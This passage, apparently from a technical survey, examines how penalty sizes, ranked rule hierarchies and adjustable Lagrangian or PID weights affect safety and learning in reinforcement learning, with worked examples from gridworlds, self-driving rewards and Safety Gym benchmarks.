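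No single penalty can separate every pair of actions in which one has a risk just below the limit and the other a risk just above it. The bound becomes usable if there is a gap between the risks, because q can then be larger than p. Suppose that acceptable actions have a risk below 1%, while all others lead to failure within ten steps at least half the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, C must then exceed about 1.24 per step, nearly 12 times the deterministic figure.

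### A penalty from diameter and controllability

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty for stochastic environments as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe for any task rewards within known limits. A policy is safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in failure, which may be above zero.

Two properties of the environment determine the size of the penalty. The diameter is the longest time, on average, that an agent can take to finish an episode, among policies that are certain to finish. Controllability describes how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. In the original form of the theory, it serves as the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' probabilities of a safe finish. The penalty is then

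(highest task reward − lowest task reward) × diameter / controllability.

As in the planning calculation, the formula divides the largest possible advantage in task rewards by the smallest safety gain that must outweigh it.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a chain-walk, a small problem in which an agent moves along a row of states, to show that small penalties could leave the optimal policy unsafe and large ones could lengthen training. An invented version with two corridors shows how the formula works. The short corridor takes one step and ends safely 80% of the time. The long one takes ten steps and ends safely 90% of the time, with a risk of falling only on the last step. Each step gives a reward of −1, unless the agent falls, in which case that step's reward is −P instead.

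The average return is −0.8 − 0.2P for the short corridor and −9.9 − 0.1P for the long one, so the robot prefers the safer, longer corridor only if P is above 91. If task rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 0, the reward range is 1, the diameter is 10 and controllability is 0.1. The formula gives 1 × 10 / 0.1 = 100, slightly more than the 91 needed for this reward. If the short corridor were safe 89% of the time, the penalty would have to be above 901, and the formula would give 1,000.

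For any penalty below the Minmax penalty, there is some task reward for which an optimal policy is unsafe. The theory originally made a stronger claim, that any penalty smaller than the formula's value gives an unsafe policy for every task reward, but the two corridors are a counterexample. With the first set of numbers, a penalty of 95 is below 100 and still makes the robot take the safer corridor. If every task reward is 0, which is also within the permitted range, any positive penalty is enough, as it was for the satellite that earned points only at its target.

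The 2024 version of *ROSARL* replaces the exact formula with lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard. In practice, the agent estimates a penalty from its own value function as it learns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the method, which uses the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated. This version adds no new settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

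Setting the penalty to the difference between two values does not explicitly correct for low controllability. In the corridor example with the 80% and 90% success rates, the penalty would settle at about 10 if the estimates were exact and a finished episode had a value of 0. The lowest value is at the first square of the long corridor, which is nine steps from the end and carries a 10% risk of falling. With a penalty of 10, the robot would take the short corridor and fall twice as often as necessary. Estimates made during training can be further apart than the exact values, so the penalty might be larger in practice, but the rule does not ensure that it reaches 91.

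The experiments are more encouraging than this example. In Lava Gridworld, an agent starts beside lava and has to reach a goal while random slips interfere with its moves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested three slip probabilities between 0 and 0.5. Without slips, a relatively small learned penalty was enough for the agent to take the short route safely. As slips became more frequent, the learned penalty grew and the agent took a longer route away from the lava. Some failures were unavoidable because the agent started beside lava.

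The experiments also included a navigation task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tests, changed so that hitting a hazard ended the episode. All the comparison agents, including two trained with constrained methods and a cost limit of zero, learned short, risky routes and continued to hit hazards fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less reward, because the reward favoured moving straight towards the goal.

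In the original task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if there is a collision. The learned penalty still reduced violations during training, but the agent struggled to collect reward while avoiding hazards. The theory covers only failures that end the episode, so it does not apply here.

### What an oversized penalty costs

The size of the penalty affects how an agent reaches an optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues' theorem suggests choosing an enormous penalty when p* is unknown, but it describes only an agent that has already found such a policy. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward.

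The effect of a heavy penalty can outlast early training. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) argues that heavy penalties at the start discourage exploration, so the agent collects data from a narrow region and overfits to it. Agents trained with constrained policy optimisation, which keeps an estimated cost below a limit, became overly cautious as the limit fell. Resetting the agent is a known remedy for this kind of overfitting, but a reset agent could repeat dangerous mistakes in a safety-critical task.

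A large penalty, like the large offset in the routing problem, makes small differences in value hard to learn. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the value of a safe state lies between 0 and 2, while the threshold penalty is 4,095. An error of 0.1% of that penalty is about 4, twice the whole range of safe values. With a discount factor of 0.99, safe values lie between 0 and 100 and the threshold is only 12.7, so the same relative error would hardly matter. If a cautious designer used a penalty of 100,000 instead, the error would be 100, as large as the whole range of safe values.

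In a neural network, learning about one state also changes the estimates for similar states. The penalty can therefore lower the estimated values of safe states near the edge of the kernel, although in the theorem those values don't depend on the penalty. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

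Many learning algorithms, including the one Thomas and colleagues adapted, also give the agent a bonus for behaving randomly, which encourages exploration. A setting called the temperature controls the size of this bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that a high enough temperature makes the bonus outweigh any fixed penalty. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature, but according to the paper, too high a penalty can make learned value functions numerically unstable.

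Recent experiments show that a penalty size that works well for one task can be wrong for another. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), a safeguard corrects unsafe actions and a penalty discourages the agent from proposing them. Every penalty factor tested gave stable learning on a pendulum task, but a simulated four-rotor drone needed the higher ones. A low factor gave the best convergence on a navigation task, where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the actions that looked best for the task were usually unsafe. Because the safeguard handled safety, the settings differed mainly in how well the agent learned.

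The effect of a penalty weight also depends on the scale of the cost it multiplies. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) has an agent explore widely while avoiding holes. When the researchers reduced the cost of a hole to 2, they needed a larger weight to get similar results. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000 for its comparison agents. The researchers started the drone version from a policy that could already follow a path, partly to avoid poor early exploration. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent that learns the task before it encounters the penalty avoids some of the harm a large penalty can do to learning.

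Several modest penalties can add up to one that is too large. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model that typically earned rewards of 0.1 to 0.8 and could lose points for echoing its prompt, repeating itself, lacking diversity or giving an empty response. The model fell back on copying its prompt and other familiar text, despite the penalty for echoing. The researchers then cut the penalties by 60–75%, and they recommend keeping the total below half the typical reward. That limit suits preferences about style but would be too low for a rule that has to come first. The paper gives 0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the total after the cut, so the harmful level is unclear.

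In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe how a safer policy produces fewer examples of violations, which makes it harder to estimate which states still allow the agent to stay safe. The poorer estimates then make the policy less safe. The Pong agent that had to repeat a mistake now and then to relearn its consequences had a similar problem, and a larger penalty would not have given it more examples to learn from.

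## Ranked traffic rules and collision penalties in driving

Calculating a sufficient penalty requires facts that designers of self-driving cars seldom have, such as the longest possible delay between a mistake and a crash. Most have chosen the collision penalty by trial and error instead. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For eight of these, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and in every case they had adjusted it until the agent drove acceptably.

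### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Knox and colleagues test whether a collision penalty is large enough by comparing the undiscounted returns of three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked, which is always an option.

A driving reward should score staying parked higher than crashing. Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for nine rewards, and seven of them scored the crash higher. For example, the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 gives a point for every metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 for a collision that does maximum damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway returns about 501 and staying parked returns 0. One of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

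For the two rewards that passed this check, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car would have to crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked have the same average return when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

At this indifference point, the car completes p / (1 − p) trips for every crash and drives half of the trip that ends in the crash. The distance per collision is therefore the route length times (p / (1 − p) + 0.5).

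One of these rewards, for crossing intersections, gives 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. The other is for driving among pedestrians, and its collision penalty grows with the car's speed.

| | Intersections | Among pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a successful trip | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Return of staying parked | −1 | −120 |
| Return of a crash halfway | −10.1 | −2,342 |
| p at the indifference point | 0.835 | 0.962 |
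| Kilometres per collision | 0.11 | 1.02 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians, but its value of p follows from −2,342.)

Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, staying parked scores better than driving only if the car crashes more than about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and cover all kinds of roads. The result also depends on the time limit, since a parked car loses points until time runs out. If the limit for the intersection task rises from 20 seconds to 60, as it did in some of the original experiments, the break-even distance per collision falls from 110 metres to about 47. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

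Moving the indifference point to 2,000 km per collision would require raising the intersection reward's collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. The difference of 1.8 between a successful trip and staying parked would then be hard to learn.

A heavy penalty could also teach an unskilled agent not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. In *DriveMind* (2025), agents that lost a point for a collision and earned nothing for driving learned inaction, as the proof-writing model did, and converged to speeds near zero.

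Hand-set penalties remain common. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a large collision penalty so that avoiding collisions outweighs every other objective. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same −10 for crashing, leaving the lane, or stopping in it, so a car that can avoid a crash only by stopping in its lane is penalized as much as if it had crashed. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), the agent learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision. The lost reward acted as the penalty, as it does when a violation ends the episode.

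### Weights that preserve a ranking

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most driving rewards add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which gives none of them priority. They recommend rulebooks, sets of rules ordered by importance.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, convert such an order into a single number. Their rule hierarchy is a list of N rules, with the most important first. A planned trajectory either satisfies or violates each rule, so there are 2^N possible combinations, which the hierarchy ranks lexicographically. Each rule i also has a robustness score ρᵢ. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. The reward is the sum, over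 all the rules, of

a^(N − i + 1) × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ / N,

where step(ρᵢ) is 0 for a negative score and 1 otherwise. Their Theorem 1 states that if a is greater than 2 and every score lies between −a/2 and a/2, a trajectory with a better rank always has a higher reward. The terms ρᵢ / N add up to the average robustness, which breaks ties between trajectories of the same rank.

Suppose the three rules are to avoid collisions, stay off the shoulder and stay in the lane. With a = 2.01, their weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01.

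| Rank | Rules satisfied | Reward before the tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 14.17 |
| 2 | Collision, shoulder | 12.16 |
| 3 | Collision, lane | 10.13 |
| 4 | Collision | 8.12 |
| 5 | Shoulder, lane | 6.05 |
| 6 | Shoulder | 4.04 |
| 7 | Lane | 2.01 |
| 8 | None | 0 |

The collision rule's weight of 8.12 exceeds the combined weight of the two lower rules, 4.04 + 2.01 = 6.05, by 2.07, so satisfying both lower rules can't make up for a collision. The average robustness lies between −1.005 and 1.005, so the tie-break can shift the comparison by at most 2.01, just less than that margin.

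With a base below 2, the lower rules together outweigh the top one if there are enough of them. With a base of 1.9, this first happens at five rules, where the top weight is 24.8 and the other four add up to 25.4. With a base of exactly 2, each weight exceeds the sum of the lower ones by 2, however many rules there are. The proof allows the tie-break to shift the comparison by 2, so it requires a base slightly above 2.

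The theorem applies to whole trajectories with known results. A reinforcement learning agent that received this reward at every step could break the collision rule for one step, losing 8.12, to stay off the shoulder for three more steps, gaining 12.12. Averaging over random outcomes can also overturn the ranking, as it did with the robot's four routes.

### The smooth version and its planner

The step function jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a planner that improves a trajectory by following gradients can't use it. Veer and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A constant c sets its steepness.

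The theorem does not cover this version, and the ranking can fail near the boundary of a rule. With c = 30, the value used in an illustration, a trajectory that satisfies the collision rule by a margin of 0.01 receives 57% of the rule's weight, while one that violates it by 0.01 receives 43%, a difference of about 1.2 points. If the trajectory that violates the collision rule keeps to the lane and the other doesn't, it gains about 2 points and scores higher.

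A steeper curve narrows the range in which this can happen, but leaves a smaller gradient elsewhere. At a robustness of −0.5 and c = 30, the collision rule's term is almost flat. Nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the tie-break, which treats every rule alike. The planner therefore needs a good starting point. It first scores 7,776 rough trajectories, built from six combinations of acceleration and steering, then refines the best one in ten gradient steps.

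Veer and colleagues tested the planner in six simulated situations with the same settings throughout. In three of them, a stationary car blocked the lane:

- When the planner's car was too fast to stop and there was a gap in the next lane, it changed lanes.
- When another vehicle filled that gap, it passed on the shoulder.
- When it was slow enough to stop, it stopped, which broke only the lower-priority rule on minimum speed.

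In the other situations, the vehicle passed a double-parked car without leaving its lane, and twice stopped at a stop sign, then waited or crossed depending on traffic. Planning took 0.09 to 0.11 seconds on average and at most 0.133 seconds. Checking every combination of rules could have required solving 64 optimisation problems for the six road rules, or 128 for the seven rules at intersections.

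These runs show that the method is fast enough to use while driving and can choose sensibly which rule to break. They do not show that it drives better than a planner with a weighted reward, because Veer and colleagues did not compare it with any other planner. The method also received the other vehicles' future movements, which a real car would have to predict.

### Graded violations

A reward based only on which rules are satisfied or violated ignores how serious each violation is. If every available trajectory ends in a collision, the reward above ranks a severe collision within the lane higher than a mild one outside it. A designer might prefer to minimise the severity of the collision first and then consider the lane.

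No fixed weight can express this order when violations can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the top rule measures how many metres a car intrudes on a cyclist's safety clearance, the lower rule measures delay in minutes, and the planner minimises w × intrusion + delay. The planner will then accept any intrusion smaller than 1/w metres to save one minute. With w = 1,000, it will accept just under a millimetre to save a minute and almost 6 centimetres to save an hour. A larger w makes the acceptable intrusion smaller, but no finite w reduces it to zero.

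Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, use a sequence of growing weights instead. For three rules with violations r₁, r₂ and r₃, the planner minimises

λ²r₁ + λr₂ + r₃

and increases λ as it goes. For any two decisions, the weighted sum eventually puts them in the right order and keeps them there. If one decision is better by 0.001 on the top rule and worse by 1 on the second, with no difference on the third, λ must exceed 1,000. No single value works for every pair, and Penlington and colleagues note that in general no single real number can represent a lexicographic order.

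Starting with a huge λ would make the planner ignore the lower rules from the outset. The usual alternative, preemptive optimisation, has a similar weakness. It minimises violations of the top rule alone, then violations of the next rule without making the first worse, and so on. If several decisions satisfy the top rule, it may settle on one from which it can't reach a good solution for the lower rules.

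How fast λ grows therefore matters. In a test problem with two variables, the violation of the top rule is (y² − 1)², which is zero along the lines y = 1 and y = −1. The violation of the lower rule is (x − 1)² + (y − 2)², so the best solution is x = 1, y = 1. Penlington and colleagues started the search from 10,000 random points.

| λ at step k | Searches that reached the best solution |
|---|---|
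| 1.1^k | 2.5% |
| 1 + 0.1k | 73.5% |
| (k + 1)^(1/4) | 100% |

When λ is below about 3.3, the weighted sum has one minimum, near the line y = 1. Above that value, a second minimum appears near y = −1 and can trap any search that has not yet crossed over. The linear schedule passes this value at step 24 and the slowest schedule at step 121, which gave every search time to cross. With the exponential schedule, the lower-ranked rule's influence fades so fast that it can move the solution only a limited distance, however long the search continues.

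The convergence theorem is weaker than these results. It guarantees only that the search approaches stationary points of the top rule, where small changes bring no immediate improvement. Such a point may still violate the top rule, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the search will approach. Preemptive optimisation has the same guarantee.

Penlington and colleagues compared the two methods on recorded Waymo traffic, with five rules covering collisions, the correct side of the road, speed, arrival and lane keeping. The methods tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. In another scenario, a vehicle cuts in and joins a traffic jam ahead of the car. Changing lanes breaks the lowest-ranked rule but brings the car closer to its destination. The new method changed lanes in 14 of 15 variants of this scenario and had the better lexicographic result in 13, while the preemptive method stayed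 behind the traffic in all 15.

The exceptions were serious, and in one of them the vehicle that cut in pushed the car onto the shoulder. The new method's average violation of the collision rule across the 15 variants was 0.0038, compared with 0.00006 for the preemptive method. The preemptive method would therefore rank higher if the lexicographic order were applied to these averages.

The weights also stayed far from a strict ranking. In the driving tests, λ was (k + 1)^(1/8) at step k, and each plan used 480 steps, so λ ended at about 2.2. A unit of collision violation then counted 2.2 times as much as a unit on the next rule and 22 times as much as a unit of lane keeping. The advantage in the cut-in scenario therefore supports considering all the rules together, and a fixed weighted sum might have achieved much of the same advantage. Penlington and colleagues did not test a fixed weighted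 sum on the driving scenarios.

### Ranked and weighted rewards in recent driving research

Some recent learned driving policies use traffic rules without ranking them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores of all the rules that apply to a scene, so each has equal weight and counts for less as more rules apply. It then adds a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids weights by training on each rule in a separate phase, with that rule's robustness as the reward. Separate training does not by itself determine which rule should give way when two conflict.

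Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, derive reward weights from a ranking. Progress has a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. A collision-risk term ranks alongside progress. Rulebooks often put progress last, but the researchers expected this could teach the agent to stay still. They trained agents on three versions of the reward and tested them at intersections without traffic lights. The table shows the share of trips that ended in a collision.

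| Traffic density | Traffic rules and progress | With style and comfort added | With risk added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| 1.0 | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |

The risk term prevented many collisions, but it also increased the share of trips on which the car left the road, from 0% to 12.8% in the densest traffic. The drop in collisions is evidence for warning the agent before a collision instead of only penalising it afterwards. The results provide little evidence about ranking, because the experiment did not include an agent trained on the same terms with unranked weights.

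The terms are also graded and add up over time, so the weights do not enforce the ranking. Abouelazm and colleagues do not want an agent to hit an obstacle just to avoid the penalty for waiting behind it. In their reward, a stationary car loses at least 0.125 per step for being below its desired speed, and the penalty for a collision at very low speed is about 25. Without discounting, the penalty for waiting 200 steps is as large as the penalty for the collision. A discount factor of 0.99 would limit this loss from waiting to 12.5, so discounting would help keep the car safe here.

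Someone also has to choose the order of the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, starts with one order and compares the results with human preferences. An algorithm then swaps the priorities of two groups of rules whenever this improves the agreement, and stops when no swap does.

In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to compare a ranking directly with a weighted sum. Their agents learn from stored data, and the benchmarks include simulated driving. Training first reduces the safety costs in order of priority, then increases the reward using the same network. Yang and colleagues report that this method outperformed the baselines and performed best within the safety limits.

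The final phase is not strictly lexicographic, because Yang and colleagues subtract the safety costs from the reward, with weights that can adjust during training. They do this to stop the network from forgetting what it learned about safety. Their bound on safety violations covers the policy from the safety phase, but the car would use the policy from the reward phase, and they assume that the later training preserves safety.

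## Penalty weights adjusted during training in Safety Gym

A designer who can't say how large a collision penalty should be may still be able to say how many collisions are acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead of a fine, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier. Because the car may still have some collisions, safety has priority only until the collision rate falls to the limit.

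### Robots, hazards and a limit of 25

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the simulated tasks that OpenAI released as Safety Gym. Each task uses one of three robots. Point slides over a flat floor and has separate controls for turning and driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo has four legs with twelve joints. The robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of goals. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent can't gain by ending it early.

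The floor contains things to avoid, such as fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and circular danger zones called hazards. A hazard is only a marked area, so driving through it doesn't slow the robot down. The layout changes at random before each episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. Nine of the 18 tasks with constraints have a denser set of obstacles.

The agent receives the task reward and the safety cost as separate numbers. The cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. In the original experiments, the average cost per episode had to be at most 25, so a robot could spend up to 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact.

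Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't. This is the feasibility rule from Deb's tournament, applied to trained agents instead of candidate solutions. Among agents that meet the limit, they compare the return and the cost rate over all of training.

### Raising and lowering the weight

Let J_r be the average return, J_c the average cost, d the cost limit and λ the multiplier. The Lagrangian method combines them in one expression,

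J_r − λ(J_c − d).

The agent changes its policy to increase this expression, while the training program changes λ to decrease it. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The program calculates the average cost J_c.
3. The program replaces λ with the larger of 0 and λ + K(J_c − d), where K is a small positive number.
4. The agent updates its policy, using the task reward minus λ times the cost.

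The weight therefore rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. It can't become negative, because a negative weight would reward unsafe contact. The table shows three updates with d = 25, K = 0.01 and an initial weight of 0.5.

| Update | Average cost | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.01 × 40 = +0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.01 × 20 = +0.2 | 1.1 |
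| 3 | 15 | 0.01 × (−10) = −0.1 | 1.0 |

After the second update, the agent loses 1.1 points for each unsafe step, more than twice as many as at the start. The penalty weight rose in that update because the cost, although down from 65 to 45, was still above the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weight, the multiplier, as a learned price of violating the constraint.

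Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the Lagrangian method to a fixed penalty. A designer can't calculate the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training, and a penalty that gives a safe final policy may still allow many violations during training. The Lagrangian method handles the first problem better than the second, since the penalty weight usually rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

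### The original comparison

The benchmark included PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Ray and colleagues trained each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates the penalty weight from scratch at every update. CPO predicts how small policy changes would affect reward and cost, then chooses the change with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to meet the cost limit. If no small change would meet it, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost regardless of the effect on reward.

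The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. Both columns are relative to PPO without constraints.

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The Lagrangian agents came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept more of the return, but its excess over the limit was more than half of PPO's. Earlier experiments by CPO's developers had favoured CPO. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in CPO's predictions on these harder tasks, but they also tuned every method by hand and left out a failure predictor that the earlier experiments had used.

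"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues against fixed penalties, but its experiments include none except for the unconstrained agents, whose penalty was in effect zero. The results therefore can't show that an adjusted weight is better than a well-chosen fixed one.

On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.00 times that of unconstrained PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05 times. Their costs were close to the limit, but a robot can keep its cost low by hardly moving, since it then seldom touches anything. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk, so the robot was not too hard to control.

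A weight that rises too high early in training could produce this kind of freezing. Suppose a robot keeps stumbling into hazards until λ reaches 9. Avoiding one unsafe step is then worth 9 points of task reward, so the agent has little reason to practise walking. If it stands still and its cost drops to zero, the weight falls by only 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 per update and takes 36 updates to return to zero. By then, the agent may have lost what it had learned about walking.

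### Oscillation, overshoot and the PID controller

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found that in most Safety Gym tasks, costs oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. This happens because the penalty weight adds up past violations. It rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to it. The agent then becomes more cautious than necessary, the weight falls, and the cost climbs back over the limit before the weight starts to rise again.

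A larger K shortens these swings but can make the weight erratic. On one Doggo task, K = 0.1 kept the cost under control, but the weight jumped between extremes and the return fell. Solving for the weight exactly at each update would not make it steadier. With the policy fixed, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the best weight is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value when it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a bang-bang response.

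Stooke and colleagues instead use a PID controller, a standard device for keeping a machine at a set speed or temperature. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms in the new weight:

λ = the larger of 0 and K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂.

- Δ is the current cost minus the limit.
- I is the running total of Δ, which can't fall below zero. With this term alone, the controller is the ordinary Lagrangian update.
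- ∂ is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost has fallen.

For the same three batches, with K_P = K_I = 0.01, K_D = 0 and a running total that starts at 50, the weights are 1.3, 1.3 and 0.9, compared with 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 before. The proportional term raises the weight as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the agent complies. The derivative term can raise the weight even before the cost exceeds the limit. If K_D is also 0.01, for example, a rise in cost from 10 to 20 adds 0.1 to the weight.

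On a Doggo task with a limit of 50, proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I and kept the return relatively high. On another Doggo task with a limit of 200, derivative control prevented overshoot. These agents did much better than the frozen ones in the original benchmark, but they also had limits two to eight times looser and networks with memory.

The settings also depend on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right penalty weight is also 10 times as large, and a controller tuned for the old rewards responds too weakly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Training then looked nearly the same whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

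Later results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian updates, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the derivative setting K_D on two Car tasks. On the pushing task, the average cost was 35 with K_D = 1 and 121 with K_D = 0.001. On the button task, K_D = 1 gave the highest cost, 114, and K_D = 0.1 the lowest, 68. A designer who replaces a penalty weight with a controller may therefore have to tune three settings instead of one, a drawback *CSPO* (2026) also notes.

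Some newer methods learn a separate weight for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes oscillation worse, partly because a high weight learned near a hazard spreads to safe states nearby. The effect of a large penalty can spread in the same way. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to steady the updates.

### Adjusted weights against the best fixed weight

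In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the comparison missing from the original benchmark, using Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. They trained agents on each of eight tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, then compared the best fixed weight for a given cost limit with the ordinary update and a PID controller. The table shows how many of the four navigation tasks each method completed with an average cost within the limit, over ten training runs.

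| Method | Limit of 10 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian update | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| PID controller | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

No method was best throughout. The counts exaggerate some differences, since the ordinary update missed the limit of 25 by less than 2 on each of the other three tasks. The PID controller sometimes missed by more, averaging 27 unsafe steps against a limit of 10 when Point had to reach goals. Spoor and colleagues had switched off the controller's derivative term, so their results don't show how derivative control performs.

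The choice of limit often mattered more than the choice of method. On the same task, the ordinary update achieved a return of 6.6 with a limit of 10 and 22.8 with a limit of 25. On a task where Point had to drive in circles, the return hardly changed with the limit. The main practical advantage of adjusting the weight is avoiding a search over 25 weights for every task. The ordinary update often performed nearly as well as the best fixed weight.

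The Lagrangian agents in *SteinGate* were less reliable than those in the original benchmark, and their costs stayed above the limit for long periods. CPO's costs also stayed near or above the limit.

### When the limit is zero

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a machine but not for collisions with people. With a limit of zero, the ordinary update becomes λ + K × J_c, so the weight λ can never fall, because the measured cost J_c is never negative. If the average cost is 10 and K is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.1 per update, or 100 over 1,000 updates. A PID controller's running total can't fall either, although its proportional term can still shrink as the cost falls.

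A weight that climbs too high, like any oversized penalty, can stop the agent from finding the best policy. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the outcome depends heavily on the initial weight, because a low one permits unsafe behaviour and a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious. They tested ten existing methods with a limit of zero. The table gives some of their results for Point on the harder goal task, including those for their own method, SB-TRPO.

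| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| PID controller | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

CPO's low reward comes partly from its recovery steps. Suppose the parcel robot earns a reward for entering a storeroom, where it can turn left to safety or right into a stairwell. At first it enters half the time and sometimes turns right. Entering more often would increase the risk of a fall, so CPO never raises the probability of entering above 50%, even though the best safe policy always enters and always turns left.

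SB-TRPO avoids this problem by requiring each update to achieve only part of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments. This leaves the agent some freedom to learn the safe turn before it stops trying to reach the storeroom. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the lexicographic solution, which has the highest reward among policies with the lowest possible cost. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty or a limit. The proof assumes a finite problem and exact updates. In the experiment, almost a third of SB-TRPO's episodes still contained a violation.

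If safety had strict priority, CPO would rank first in the table. Wagner and colleagues instead highlight the best reward among methods that complete at least half their episodes safely, and the best safety among methods with a positive reward. Requiring a positive reward is a sensible way to exclude robots that achieve nothing, but it makes a minimum reward a second constraint.

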